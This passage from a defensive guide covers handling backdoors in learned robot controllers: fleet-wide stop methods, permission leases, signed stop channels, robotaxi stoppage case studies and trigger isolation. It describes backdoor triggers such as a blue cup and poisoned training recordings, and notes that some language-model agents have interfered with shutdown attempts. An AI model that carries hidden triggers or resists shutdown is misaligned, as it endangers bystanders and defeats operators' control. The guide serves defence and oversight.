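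A daily count is far too slow for a trigger such as a date, which could activate the backdoor in every robot at once. The example fleet does about 700 runs a minute, so the operator also needs an automatic rule that works within minutes. One possible threshold is three unexplained stops in the same minute. If the fleet has 20 independent stops a day, that many would fall in the same minute by chance about once in four years.

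### Backdoor, bad update, intrusion or new surroundings

When many robots stop on the same day, the shared cause may be a backdoor, a faulty update, an intruder or a change in the workplace. The pattern across the fleet gives a first indication of the cause, which a simple test can then check.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor | The same model at different sites, with one shared word, object, position or time | Replay the saved inputs offline, removing one element at a time |
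| Bad update | Trouble starts as each robot receives the update, under many conditions | Put the old version back on half of the affected robots, chosen at random |
| Intrusion | Trouble follows a network, an account or radio range, whatever the model version | Compare the motor commands with what the model produces from the saved inputs |
| New surroundings | One site or season, with several model versions affected | Restore the old conditions, or send an affected robot to another site |

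Suppose the 26 stops on the new version happened at six warehouses, and saved images from 24 of them show a blue cup. Blue cups appear in only 3% of that version's normal runs. When an engineer replays the images offline, the model commands a sudden turn. The turn disappears when the engineer edits out the cup, and the model also behaves normally when a red cup replaces the blue one. The old version does not react to cups of any colour.

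The behaviour is therefore in the new model's weights, and no intruder had to send a command. As with a scanner's flag, the operator can take the new version out of service without knowing whether somebody planted the behaviour.

Some of the tests can mislead. Restoring the old version fixes a bad update, but it also removes a backdoor that arrived with the update, so a successful rollback doesn't show that the fault was accidental. A change in the surroundings, such as a canteen's new blue cups, can itself be the trigger. If an intruder replaced the model file, the resulting fault looks like a backdoor when an engineer replays it. The engineer should check the hash of the file on the robot first, and use that same file in the replay.

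The replay may also fail to reproduce a real activation. Some models choose movements partly at random, and some triggers depend on what the robot did several minutes earlier. The robot should therefore save the random numbers it used and a few minutes of history. The engineer should repeat each replay many times, because one normal result doesn't rule out a backdoor.

### Releasing a new controller in stages

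An operator can limit the damage from a bad controller by installing it on a few robots first. Suppose 100 robots use a new version for a week, then 1,000 use it for another week, and then the whole fleet gets it. At 700 runs per robot per week, the first stage covers 70,000 runs, and the first two stages together cover 770,000.

| How often the trigger appears | Chance of an activation in stage one | Chance by the end of stage two | Activations a day in the full fleet |
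| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once in 10,000 runs | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 100 |
| Once in 100,000 runs | 50% | 99.95% | 10 |
| Once in 1,000,000 runs | 7% | 54% | 1 |
| Only after a date next year | 0 | 0 | None until that date, then possibly every robot |

Staged release works well against bad updates and common triggers. If the trigger appears once in 10,000 runs, a first stage of 100 robots would have about seven activations in a week, while the full fleet would have about 700. The operator can also compare the updated robots with those still on the old version, which work on the same days and in the same buildings. The comparison is fairest if the operator chooses the first 100 at random from many sites, after leaving out robots that work close to people or carry sharp tools.

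The operator still has to notice the activations among ordinary failures. At a 95% success rate, the first stage would have about 3,500 of those. If every activation causes an unexplained stop, the 100 robots would have about eight such stops in the week instead of the usual one or two, and the operator should notice the increase. If an activation only makes the arm put a box on the wrong shelf, nobody may connect the cases.

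Staged release misses a rare trigger because the early robots do too few runs. Extending the second stage from one week to four would raise the chance of meeting a one-in-a-million trigger from 54% to about 94%, but would also delay any security fix in the same update. More time doesn't help if the trigger is an object found only at sites outside the trial.

To detect a trigger tied to a date, the operator could keep a few robots running in a closed test area with their clocks set a month ahead, so that they reach the date before the rest of the fleet. This works only if the controller takes the date from a clock that the operator can set. It doesn't help if the trigger is a spoken word or an object that the attacker withholds until every robot has the new version.

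## Stopping a whole fleet

When the pattern of stops or alarms suggests a common cause, the operator may have to stop thousands of machines at once, including some that don't respond. No single method reaches every robot, so the table lists several, from those that can be used on a whole fleet at once to those that work on one robot at a time.

| Method | What it needs | How fast it acts | How it fails |
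| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote stop | A working connection and a receiver in the safety controller | Seconds, plus the time the machine takes to reach a safe state | Robots that are offline or damaged never receive the command |
| Permission lease | A timer in the safety controller and regular renewals | Within the length of the lease | A long network failure stops every robot |
| Area exclusion | Accurate positions and a way to send the boundary | Seconds to send, minutes to clear the area | Robots already inside may get stuck there, and a robot with a position error may drive in |
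| Withdrawal of a hosted model or its credentials | A model that runs on a server | At the robot's next query, or when its credentials expire | Copies of the model elsewhere keep working |
| Local stop by a bystander | A button that a stranger can find and reach safely | About a second | It stops only one robot, and there may be nobody nearby |
| Physical retrieval | Crews, vehicles, keys and a list of locations | Minutes to hours for each robot | Traffic, distance or a shortage of crews |

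Sending a stop command doesn't show that any robot has stopped. Each safety controller should reply once when it receives the command and again when the robot is in its safe state. The operator should assume that any robot that hasn't replied is still moving. In tests, some language-model agents have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the command must reach the safety controller without passing through the model.

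Area exclusion suits a problem that seems tied to a place. If all the unexplained stops have happened at six warehouses, the operator can clear the machines from those six and keep the others open. This is risky because the trigger may be an object that could turn up anywhere. The safety controller has to enforce the boundary, since a backdoored robot controller might ignore it.

### Where the model runs

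If the model runs on the operator's own servers, the operator can switch it off for the whole fleet in one step. Each robot stops getting new commands at its next query, although it may first finish a batch of movements it has already received. The safety controller then has to bring the robot to a safe state without the model.

If another company hosts the model, that company can withdraw it or cancel the operator's credentials, the digital keys that give access. If the host doesn't check for cancellations, a cancelled credential can keep working until it expires. Robots with one-hour credentials could then go on using a compromised model for up to an hour, so the operator should also be able to block the connection from its own side.

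A model stored on a robot keeps working without a connection. Deleting the model file from the download server prevents new installations but doesn't affect robots that already have it. To stop those robots, the operator needs a command that reaches the safety controller, a lease that expires, or a person at each robot.

Nobody can recall model weights once they have been released openly. The publisher can take down the download page and warn users, but it can't delete their copies and usually doesn't know who has them. It can publish the hash of the bad file, but an operator whose controller is a fine-tuned or converted copy would find no match. That operator would have to identify the base model from its acceptance record. The operator can still stop its own robots, but not anyone else's.

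### Permission leases

A permission lease is a time-limited authorisation to operate. The operator's server sends each robot a signed message that allows it to work for the next ten minutes, and the robot's safety controller starts a timer. The robot asks for a new lease every minute. If the timer runs out, the safety controller brings the robot to its safe state, so the operator can stop the fleet by no longer renewing the leases.

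Suppose the operator of the example fleet sends a stop command to all 10,000 robots and 9,500 obey. The other 500 might be out of range, or have a fault that blocks the command. If the robots run on a ten-minute lease, those 500 stop within ten minutes. Otherwise, a crew has to find each one and switch it off. At 20 minutes per robot, that takes about 167 crew-hours, or nearly 17 hours for ten crews.

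If 500 robots work around the clock, they do about 350 task runs in ten minutes. With ten crews and no lease, they would do about 17,000 before the last robot was shut off.

However, the same lease halts all 10,000 robots if the network fails for longer than ten minutes. With a renewal every minute, each robot has between nine and ten minutes left when the network fails. If robots renewed only every five minutes, the first ones would stop after five minutes. Frequent renewal keeps a fleet running through short failures and doesn't make a deliberate stop any slower. Renewing 10,000 leases every minute requires about 167 short messages a second.

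A longer lease causes fewer unwanted halts but makes the fleet slower to stop. Suppose the network has 30 outages a year that last more than a minute, four that last more than ten minutes and one that lasts more than an hour.

| Lease | Unwanted halts of the whole fleet each year | Runs by 500 unreachable robots before they stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 30 | 35 |
| 10 minutes | 4 | 350 |
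| 1 hour | 1 | 2,100 |

An operator can make these halts less disruptive. If it splits the fleet among ten separate lease servers, the failure of one halts 1,000 robots instead of 10,000. A server at each site could also renew leases while the outside connection is down, as long as someone on site can switch that server off. For road vehicles, the lease should have two stages, so that a car starts looking for a place to park several minutes before its permission ends.

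The timer should count elapsed time instead of reading a clock that someone could set back. Each request should contain a new random number, which the server includes in its signed reply. Otherwise, an attacker could record an old lease and send it again to keep a robot running.

### San Francisco, December 2025

Two recent stoppages of robotaxi fleets show what can happen when many machines stop in public places. Neither is known to involve a backdoor.

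On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can cross, then waits for an answer. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that these requests surged at about 5 p.m. The remote workers fell behind, and some cars stayed at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

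A small overload can produce long waits. Suppose a company's remote workers can answer 60 requests a minute. At 50 requests a minute, there is almost no queue. At 70, the queue grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait five minutes. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has for each car.)

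Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself, and in the rest, people retrieved it manually. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but seems to have confused stops with cars.

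The city's emergency services had trouble reaching Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already busy that day with 3,978 emergency calls, most of them unrelated to Waymo, compared with an average of 2,785.

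A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, even though the city had sent robotaxi companies two messages to avoid the area. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the first message. Area exclusion can fail this way because a message to keep out doesn't remove a car already there.

SFMTA also describes how firefighters deal with a car blocking their way. They try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker. If remote staff can't move the car, they may let a firefighter drive it. First responders moved cars in at least four incidents that day, while Waymo knew of two. Designers of other large robots should provide a similar way for a stranger to move a stopped machine without restarting its learned controller.

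City records list 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension ended new trips, but cars were still on the streets. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

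Waymo told the regulator that its cars had handled the vast majority of situations successfully and that the event raised no safety issues for the regulator's new rules. At a city hearing in March 2026, it apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic. The city's records are also incomplete, since its staff were busy with the emergency. The published figures still show that an operator shouldn't depend on remote workers to help robots one by one during a fleet-wide stop.

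Waymo has since added an automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests.

### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 stopped, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police preliminarily blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. Carscoops (2026) puts the number of cars at about 200 and reports several collisions.

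The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into fast traffic. In HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, one man describes sitting between lorries while the SOS button failed to connect and calls from the back-seat screen kept cutting off. After nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the edge of the road, but he still had to call the police to help him get off the road.

Neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had still not explained it. Two unconfirmed accounts have circulated. Carscoops cites an unnamed source who claims that Baidu engineers ordered the cars to stop on the spot and collect data. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage, without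 giving a source, to a lost connection to the company's servers, which triggered a built-in stop.

The accounts suggest different precautions. If engineers sent the command, someone should have had to approve it and check where the cars were. If the connection failed, the cars needed a better response than stopping in their lane. A lease would cause the same problem if its safe state were simply "stop". According to 凤凰网科技, a draft national standard would require a driverless car to use its on-board systems to handle a lost connection instead of relying on remote staff.

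Because of that evening's failure, regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April and ordered a safety review of the whole industry, and Baidu took hundreds of cars off the streets of Wuhan. People in some outlying districts could book rides again from August, although some reported long waits with no car available.

### Pausing before a flood

Waymo stopped its Bay Area service twice in November 2026, once during a flood and once before one. On 18 November, it paused the service at about 11 a.m., after heavy rain had flooded some streets. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that the company had been watching the storm for hours and had reduced the number of cars on the road. At least five cars still got stuck, according to the mayor. Remote staff needed half an hour to move one of them into the right-hand lane.

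Before the next storms, Waymo announced on Sunday 22 November that it would pause service at 4 a.m. on Monday. It cited the storm forecast, exceptionally high tides and official advice to avoid travel (WSB Radio, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). City officials had discussed the forecast with the company for several days, and Waymo promised to notify affected riders through its app (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). With this much notice, an operator can finish trips and park its cars while the roads are still dry and remote staff have few requests to answer.

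An operator can't predict exactly when a backdoor will activate, but may still have time to withdraw the robots in an orderly way. Suppose blue cups trigger the backdoor 24 times a day, or about once an hour, across the 1,000 warehouse robots running a new version of the controller. If the robots take half an hour to finish their tasks and park, the operator should expect at most 0.5 further activations. Stopping all the robots immediately would prevent those, but if one in 500 would block a fire exit or a busy doorway, the stop would also cause about two blockages.

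If the activations only make a robot stop or turn, the half-hour withdrawal is probably better. If they could seriously injure someone, or might soon affect every robot at once, the operator should stop the fleet immediately and send crews to the blocked exits.

### Protecting the stop channel

Anyone who gains control of a fleet's stop channel can deliberately cause a stoppage like Wuhan's. They could demand money to end it, or stop delivery robots across a city while an ambulance is trying to get through. The safeguards also have to deal with attackers who want the robots to keep running, and who might block the channel before setting off a backdoor.

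Signed commands prevent most forgeries. The robots should hold only the public key, so that a thief who takes one apart can't get a key to stop the others. Each command should name the robots it applies to and carry a serial number and an expiry time, so that nobody can record it and reuse it later. The channel should accept only commands to stop or slow down. If it could also install software or move an arm, a stolen key would be much more dangerous.

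A signature doesn't protect against an insider or a mistake by someone with a valid key. For a fleet-wide stop, the operator can require signatures from two people. Waiting for the second signature adds delay, so more than two people should hold keys, any two of whom can sign. If only two people hold keys, and each answers within five minutes 80% of the time, independently of the other, both will answer within five minutes only 64% of the time.

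| Signatures required | Chance of getting them within five minutes |
| --- | --- |
| Both of two people | 64% |
| Any three of five | 94% |
| Any two of five | 99.3% |

If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year, the chance of getting at least two of the five is about 0.1%. If one key were enough, the thief's chance of success would be about 5%. Both figures assume that the thefts are independent, which they wouldn't be if all five people kept their keys in the same phone app.

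One person should still be able to stop a single robot or slow down a whole site, because a false alarm there does much less harm. Restarting should always take two people, since a hurried restart could bring the backdoor back.

Local override provides a backup if the network or the keys fail. Anyone beside a robot should be able to stop it with a button wired to the safety controller, without a password or network connection. Trained staff should also be able to move a stopped robot slowly with manual controls, so that a false remote stop doesn't leave a hospital corridor blocked. Neither action should restart the learned controller.

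The stop also has to work when an attacker controls the robot's main computer. Some of Unitree's flaws let one compromised robot attack others nearby, so a stop command should make the safety controller stop the motors and cut power to the main computer's radios. The safety controller has its own receiver, so it can still take commands.

### Should the maker hold a stop?

Waymo and Baidu run their own fleets, so they can stop them without asking anyone else. California halted Cruise's driverless cars in 2023 by acting against one company. The decision is harder for robots that a maker has sold, because hundreds of owners may be involved.

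One reason to let the maker stop the whole fleet is that a maker receiving reports from every customer may notice a common fault long before any one owner does. Suppose 10,000 robots belong to 400 owners with 25 each, and a backdoor causes 20 strange movements a day across the fleet. Each owner would see one about every 20 days and might dismiss it, while the maker would see 20 on the first day. Another reason is speed, since many small owners have no staff on duty at night. If the maker has to telephone all 400 owners and some don't answer, their robots will keep running until morning.

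But a stop controlled by the maker gives an attacker a single target that reaches every customer's robots, as the key to Unitree's Go1 service did. The maker could also use the stop in a dispute over an unpaid bill, or a government could order the maker to disable machines abroad. Whoever uses the stop may not know that one of the robots is lifting a patient. And if the maker or someone inside the company planted the backdoor, the owner can't rely on the maker to stop the robots.

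If the maker holds the lease, then goes bankrupt and switches off its servers, every machine it has sold will stop working. To avoid this, the owner should hold the lease or have a contract that transfers it if the maker closes.

Letting the maker stop a fleet remotely is easier to justify when the machines could injure the public and their owners can't respond around the clock. The contract should disclose this power, limit it to stopping the machines, and give the owner a record of each use. Except in an emergency, the maker should also need the owner's signature. A large operator with its own control room has less reason to accept a stop controlled by the maker, and could ask for immediate warnings instead. A hospital might allow the maker to block new tasks but not to interrupt one already under way.

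### Drills

A stop system can fail for reasons that nobody notices in normal use, such as an expired certificate or a hotline with too few staff. San Francisco encountered the second problem on 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, when dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. The mayor had to text the company. After the blackout, SFMTA asked regulators to require emergency plans from robotaxi companies, with discussion exercises and, where a city asks for them, tests on the road. It wants the requirements to increase with fleet size.

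Small drills can miss faults that affect only a few robots. If 300 robots all stop correctly, then by the rule of three up to 1% of the fleet could still fail, or 100 robots out of 10,000. The operator should therefore test the whole fleet at least once a year. The fleet misses about 6,900 task runs during a ten-minute halt at an average time of day, and fewer at a quiet hour. A planned closure, such as a holiday, is a good time to test the command and the lease on every robot, provided some of them are still moving when the command arrives.

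The drills below suit the example fleet. The pass marks are suggestions, and a fleet of road vehicles would need stricter ones for blocked routes and emergency calls.

| Drill | How to run it | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote stop | Send a real command to one site each month and to the whole fleet each year, without warning the control room | 95% of robots confirm a safe state within 60 seconds, and the operator has a location for every other robot within 5 minutes |
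| Lease | Cut the connection to 100 working robots at several sites | All 100 are in a safe state within 10 minutes, and none blocks an exit |
| Hostile controller | On 10 robots, replace the learned controller with a program that ignores stop commands and keeps moving | All 10 stop |
| False commands | Send an unsigned command, an expired one, a repeated one and a fleet-wide one with a single signature | Robots reject all of them, and the control room receives an alert within a minute |
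| Authorisation | Call the key holders at 3 a.m. on a public holiday, leaving out the person who usually takes charge | Two valid signatures within 5 minutes |
| Area exclusion | Close part of a site while robots are working in it | No robot enters after 60 seconds, and those inside leave or park clear of the exits within 5 minutes |
| Model withdrawal | Cut 20 robots off from the hosted model, if the fleet uses one | All 20 reach a safe state without it |
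| Local stop | Ask visitors who have never used the robot to stop it while it moves slowly | Nine out of ten succeed within 10 seconds |
| Emergency calls | Have 30 people call the hotline within 10 minutes during a fleet-wide drill | Staff answer 28 calls within 30 seconds and the other two within 2 minutes |
| Retrieval | Give crews a list of 20 stopped robots, two of them blocking exits | Crews clear the exits first and average no more than 20 minutes a robot |
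| Restart | Try to restart a stopped robot with one signature, then with two | The first attempt fails, and the second restarts only the named robot |

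## Who can order a stop and what makers must provide

A government can rarely switch off deployed robots directly. It has to order a company to act, so its power depends on how much control that company has over the robots.

| Fleet | Who can stop the machines | What an authority can do | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owned by its operator, such as robotaxis | The operator | Suspend or restrict the operator's permit | A permit covers only one state or country |
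| Owned by customers, with an update service run by the maker, such as many humanoids and robot vacuum cleaners | Each owner, and sometimes the maker | Order the maker to fix or recall the product | The service can't reach robots that are offline |
| Owned by customers, with no such service | Each owner | Ban further sales, and order a recall or a public warning | The maker may not know where the robots are |

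In the United States, the responsible agency also depends on the type of machine. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls of road vehicles, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees recalls of household products. Industrial robots normally fall outside both systems, but OSHA, the workplace safety agency, can act against an employer who uses a dangerous one.

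### How Cruise's cars came off the road

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

An engineering analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator explains the second movement. Just before the impact, the car's laser scanners detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, so the software lost track of her position and wrongly recorded a side collision. The car was programmed to stay where it was after a frontal collision, but to pull over after this kind of side collision. The software never detected that someone was under the car. It stopped the car because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which it treated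 as a fault.

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video shown at the meeting ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. A law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors concluded that staff played or tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection probably interfered. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials, but nobody told the DMV. The firm did not interview the regulators, and it found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead them.

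The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits 11 days later.

| Date in 2023 | Step | Effect on the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 October | The crash | Other driverless cars stayed in service |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends both driverless permits | Driverless cars in California had to stop immediately |
| 26 October | Cruise pauses all driverless operations | Driverless cars in other states stopped too |
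| 7 November | Cruise files a recall covering 950 driving systems | No further cars came off the road |

Cruise could ask for a hearing, but that would not have delayed the suspension. Police could impound any car that kept operating under a suspended permit. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

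Cruise issued the recall 12 days after its driverless fleet stopped. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the company says it had already updated its supervised test cars and would update the driverless ones before they returned to service. It also says its review of the fault took about three weeks because the circumstances were rare.

A regulator that suspected a backdoor would need to act before it had a complete explanation, and the Cruise case suggests that it could. The DMV's two main reasons for its order were that the cars' performance showed they weren't safe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Neither required the DMV to identify the fault in the software. The delay came largely from missing information, and NHTSA later took separate action against Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

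### When the remedy is a software update

In a United States vehicle recall, the maker formally reports a safety defect and provides a remedy. A recall doesn't necessarily take any vehicles off the road. If the remedy is a software update, the maker may finish the repair before the public hears about the recall.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes on 18 May 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, decided on a recall on 8 June, and updated all 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June. The report is dated 2 July, three days after the last update. Waymo owns every car, so it had no outside owners to notify.

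The restriction in May reduced the danger immediately. The update was supposed to make it safe to lift that restriction, but it didn't work well enough. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports 11 more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, noting that the latest incidents had happened despite the earlier corrections.

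The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its cars continued to operate on ordinary streets. Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November while still working on a permanent remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). By then, it had taken all 4,488 cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

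A completed recall therefore shows that every car has the new software, but not that the software has fixed the problem. NHTSA is also asking whether a Waymo update from late 2025 stopped the company's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, as intended. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

Recalls are harder when customers own the machines. A maker with an update service can send the fix to every connected robot, but some owners will have turned updates off. Without such a service, the maker has to find each owner, including people who bought second-hand.

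### Emergency instructions in California

California law also lets emergency officials give instructions to a driverless fleet without going through the DMV. Under a provision of AB 1777 that took effect on 1 July 2026, they can send a company an electronic message marking an area that its cars must leave or avoid. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* gives a time limit of two minutes. Under the law, the company must direct its fleet within that time, but a car stuck in traffic could take longer to leave.

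The DMV approved the accompanying rules on 28 April 2026. They also require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, which would have helped San Francisco's dispatchers during the 2025 blackout. A company whose cars break an area restriction can have its permit restricted or suspended.

These powers apply whatever the cause of the emergency, but cars must keep driving to obey an order to leave an area. If officials suspect that the driving controller is compromised, they need the company to bring the cars to a safe state instead.

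### Which duties cover a backdoor in the weights

Most cybersecurity law addresses intruders and flaws in ordinary software. Of the European and UN rules below, only the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions poisoned data and models.

| Rule | When it applies | Duties for ordinary software | Does it cover a backdoor in the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 155, vehicle cybersecurity | In the EU, new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 | Manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and monitor attacks | Only through the general duty to manage risks |
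| UN Regulation 156, vehicle software updates | The same dates | Protect updates from tampering and record software versions | It covers a model altered during delivery, but not one compromised before the maker approves it |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | From 20 January 2027 | Protect safety-critical software and keep evidence of changes | Not by name, but it requires limits on what the machine does |
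| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Fix flaws, supply security updates and report attacks | Probably, if someone could exploit it |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Resist attempts to alter a high-risk system | Yes, it names data poisoning and model poisoning |

The two UN regulations cover road vehicles in countries that apply them, and the United States does not. To get a vehicle type approved, a maker must first have separate approved processes for managing cyber risks and updates. Neither regulation requires the maker to scan a learned controller for triggers.

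The Machinery Regulation is more useful for warehouse robots and industrial humanoids, although it excludes most household appliances. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard. A machine whose behaviour can change through learning must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. An autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person stop it remotely or send it to a safe position, and it must not operate when that function is inactive. These requirements can limit the harm from an undiscovered backdoor.

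The regulation also requires a machine to show which safety-related software is installed and to record changes to it. A buyer can compare this information with the acceptance record. The comparison would reveal a substituted model if the maker treats the model's weights as safety-related software, so the buyer should ask for that in the contract.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products, including robot vacuum cleaners, but not cars approved under EU vehicle law. From December 2027, makers will have to provide free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. They already have to report any flaw that an attacker is exploiting, sending a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users.

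Suppose a canteen buys new blue cups and they happen to activate a backdoor in the Porter 2. This would probably not start the 24-hour deadline, because nobody has exploited the flaw. Evidence that someone had used a cup to trigger the robots on purpose would start it, and so might the discovery that an intruder had put the compromised model into the maker's release, because makers must also report severe security incidents. Operators shouldn't rely on these duties for early warnings and should ask for a contract that requires the maker to report any unexplained dangerous behaviour.

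Article 15 of the AI Act requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or ready-made components used in training. This covers the supply-chain attacks behind many backdoors, but the article doesn't set a detection rate or require any particular scan. It applies only to high-risk systems, and a learned controller doesn't automatically count as one. It also doesn't apply directly to cars approved under EU vehicle law.

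Amendments made in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as managing critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. Because machinery has its own regulation, the buyer of an industrial robot should ask the supplier to state in writing whether Article 15 applies. If it doesn't, the buyer can put the same duties in the contract.

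### Restrictions by country of origin

Some US measures restrict products according to who made them. The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles has been in force since March 2025. Starting with model year 2027, it bars the sale of new passenger vehicles containing certain software, including automated driving systems, from companies linked to China or Russia. A similar ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030.

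In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission separately stopped approving new foreign-made drone models, though it later exempted some. Models it had already approved could stay on sale.

Measures aimed at ground robots have not gone as far. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into imports of robots and industrial machinery in September 2025, which could lead to tariffs. The American Security Robotics Act, a bill in Congress, would stop federal agencies from buying or using ground robots from companies linked to China and other designated countries. It would not stop a private company from buying a Chinese humanoid for its own use.

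The best security argument for these measures is that a maker with an update service can replace a clean controller with a compromised one after the sale, and a government with power over the maker might force it to do so. The government could also demand data from the robots or order them all to stop. No scan at delivery can rule this out. The undocumented remote service in Unitree's Go1 shows that a maker can have this kind of access without its customers knowing, although nobody has shown that the Chinese government used it.

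A model's country of origin doesn't show whether it is free of backdoors. An American company can end up with a backdoor by fine-tuning a model from an unknown source, hiring a dishonest contractor or training on a shared dataset that contains three poisoned recordings, while a Chinese company can supply a clean model with complete records. The connected-vehicle rule exempts software supplied before 17 March 2026, provided that no company covered by the ban maintains or changes it afterwards. That condition ends the maker's access, but a backdoor planted before that date would remain in the car.

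Restrictions by origin are therefore a reasonable way to limit a foreign government's access to a fleet, but a poor way to find backdoors. A controller that meets them still needs the same provenance checks, scans and independent limits as any other. A buyer who is free to choose a foreign robot can reduce the risk from updates by blocking the robot's connection to its maker and installing only files that have passed the buyer's own checks. This may mean giving up cloud features and waiting longer for security fixes.

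## Removing the backdoor and returning machines to service

Once the fleet has stopped, the operator should switch off automatic updates and copy the compromised model and the logs before anyone starts repairs. An update can overwrite them, and without them nobody may ever learn what the trigger was.

### Preserving the evidence

Each alarm should already have saved the inputs, the motor commands and the model's hash. The engineers should also copy each affected robot's complete model file, the software and settings around it, and the safety controller's log. They should record a hash of each copy and leave two or three affected robots untouched, with their radios off, in case someone later thinks of another check.

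Joint readings matter as much as camera images, because an arm's starting position can be the trigger. The log should record the joint sensors' measurements and the readings the controller received. In the poisoned recordings that Syeda and Elmahallawy made, the model receives shifted joint readings at every step, regardless of the arm's actual position. On a working robot, a mismatch between the two would suggest that someone was altering the data before it reached the model.

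The model's internal signals take up far more space. Suppose a model has 32 layers, handles 300 tokens per query, and represents each token in each layer as 4,096 two-byte numbers. One query then produces about 79 megabytes of signals, and a one-minute run with a query every 0.4 seconds produces about 12 gigabytes. A robot could keep the signals from the few seconds before an alarm and discard the rest. Engineers can recalculate all the signals from the saved inputs, the model file and the random numbers, and check the results against the signals the robot kept.

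### Isolating the trigger

In the example fleet, 1,000 robots run a new version of the controller that has made robots turn suddenly when a blue cup was in view. Those robots do 100,000 runs a day. If 3% of the runs include a blue cup, that is 3,000 runs, yet only 24 ended in an unexplained stop. Either the cup triggers the backdoor only in certain positions or together with something else, or most activations don't cause a stop. The engineers need to know which, because a cleaning method or retest that uses the wrong trigger could miss the backdoor.

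Investigators can start by listing everything in a saved run that might matter, such as each object, each word of the instruction, the starting position and the time. They then replay the run offline with one item removed or changed. If the machine's unwanted turn disappears, the trigger depends on that item. With 16 items, this takes 16 sets of replays. Removing half the list at a time would take only about four, but it can fail if the trigger is a word and an object together, because the two may fall in different halves. Removing single items can also fail if the run contains two objects that can each activate the backdoor, because removing one leaves the other.

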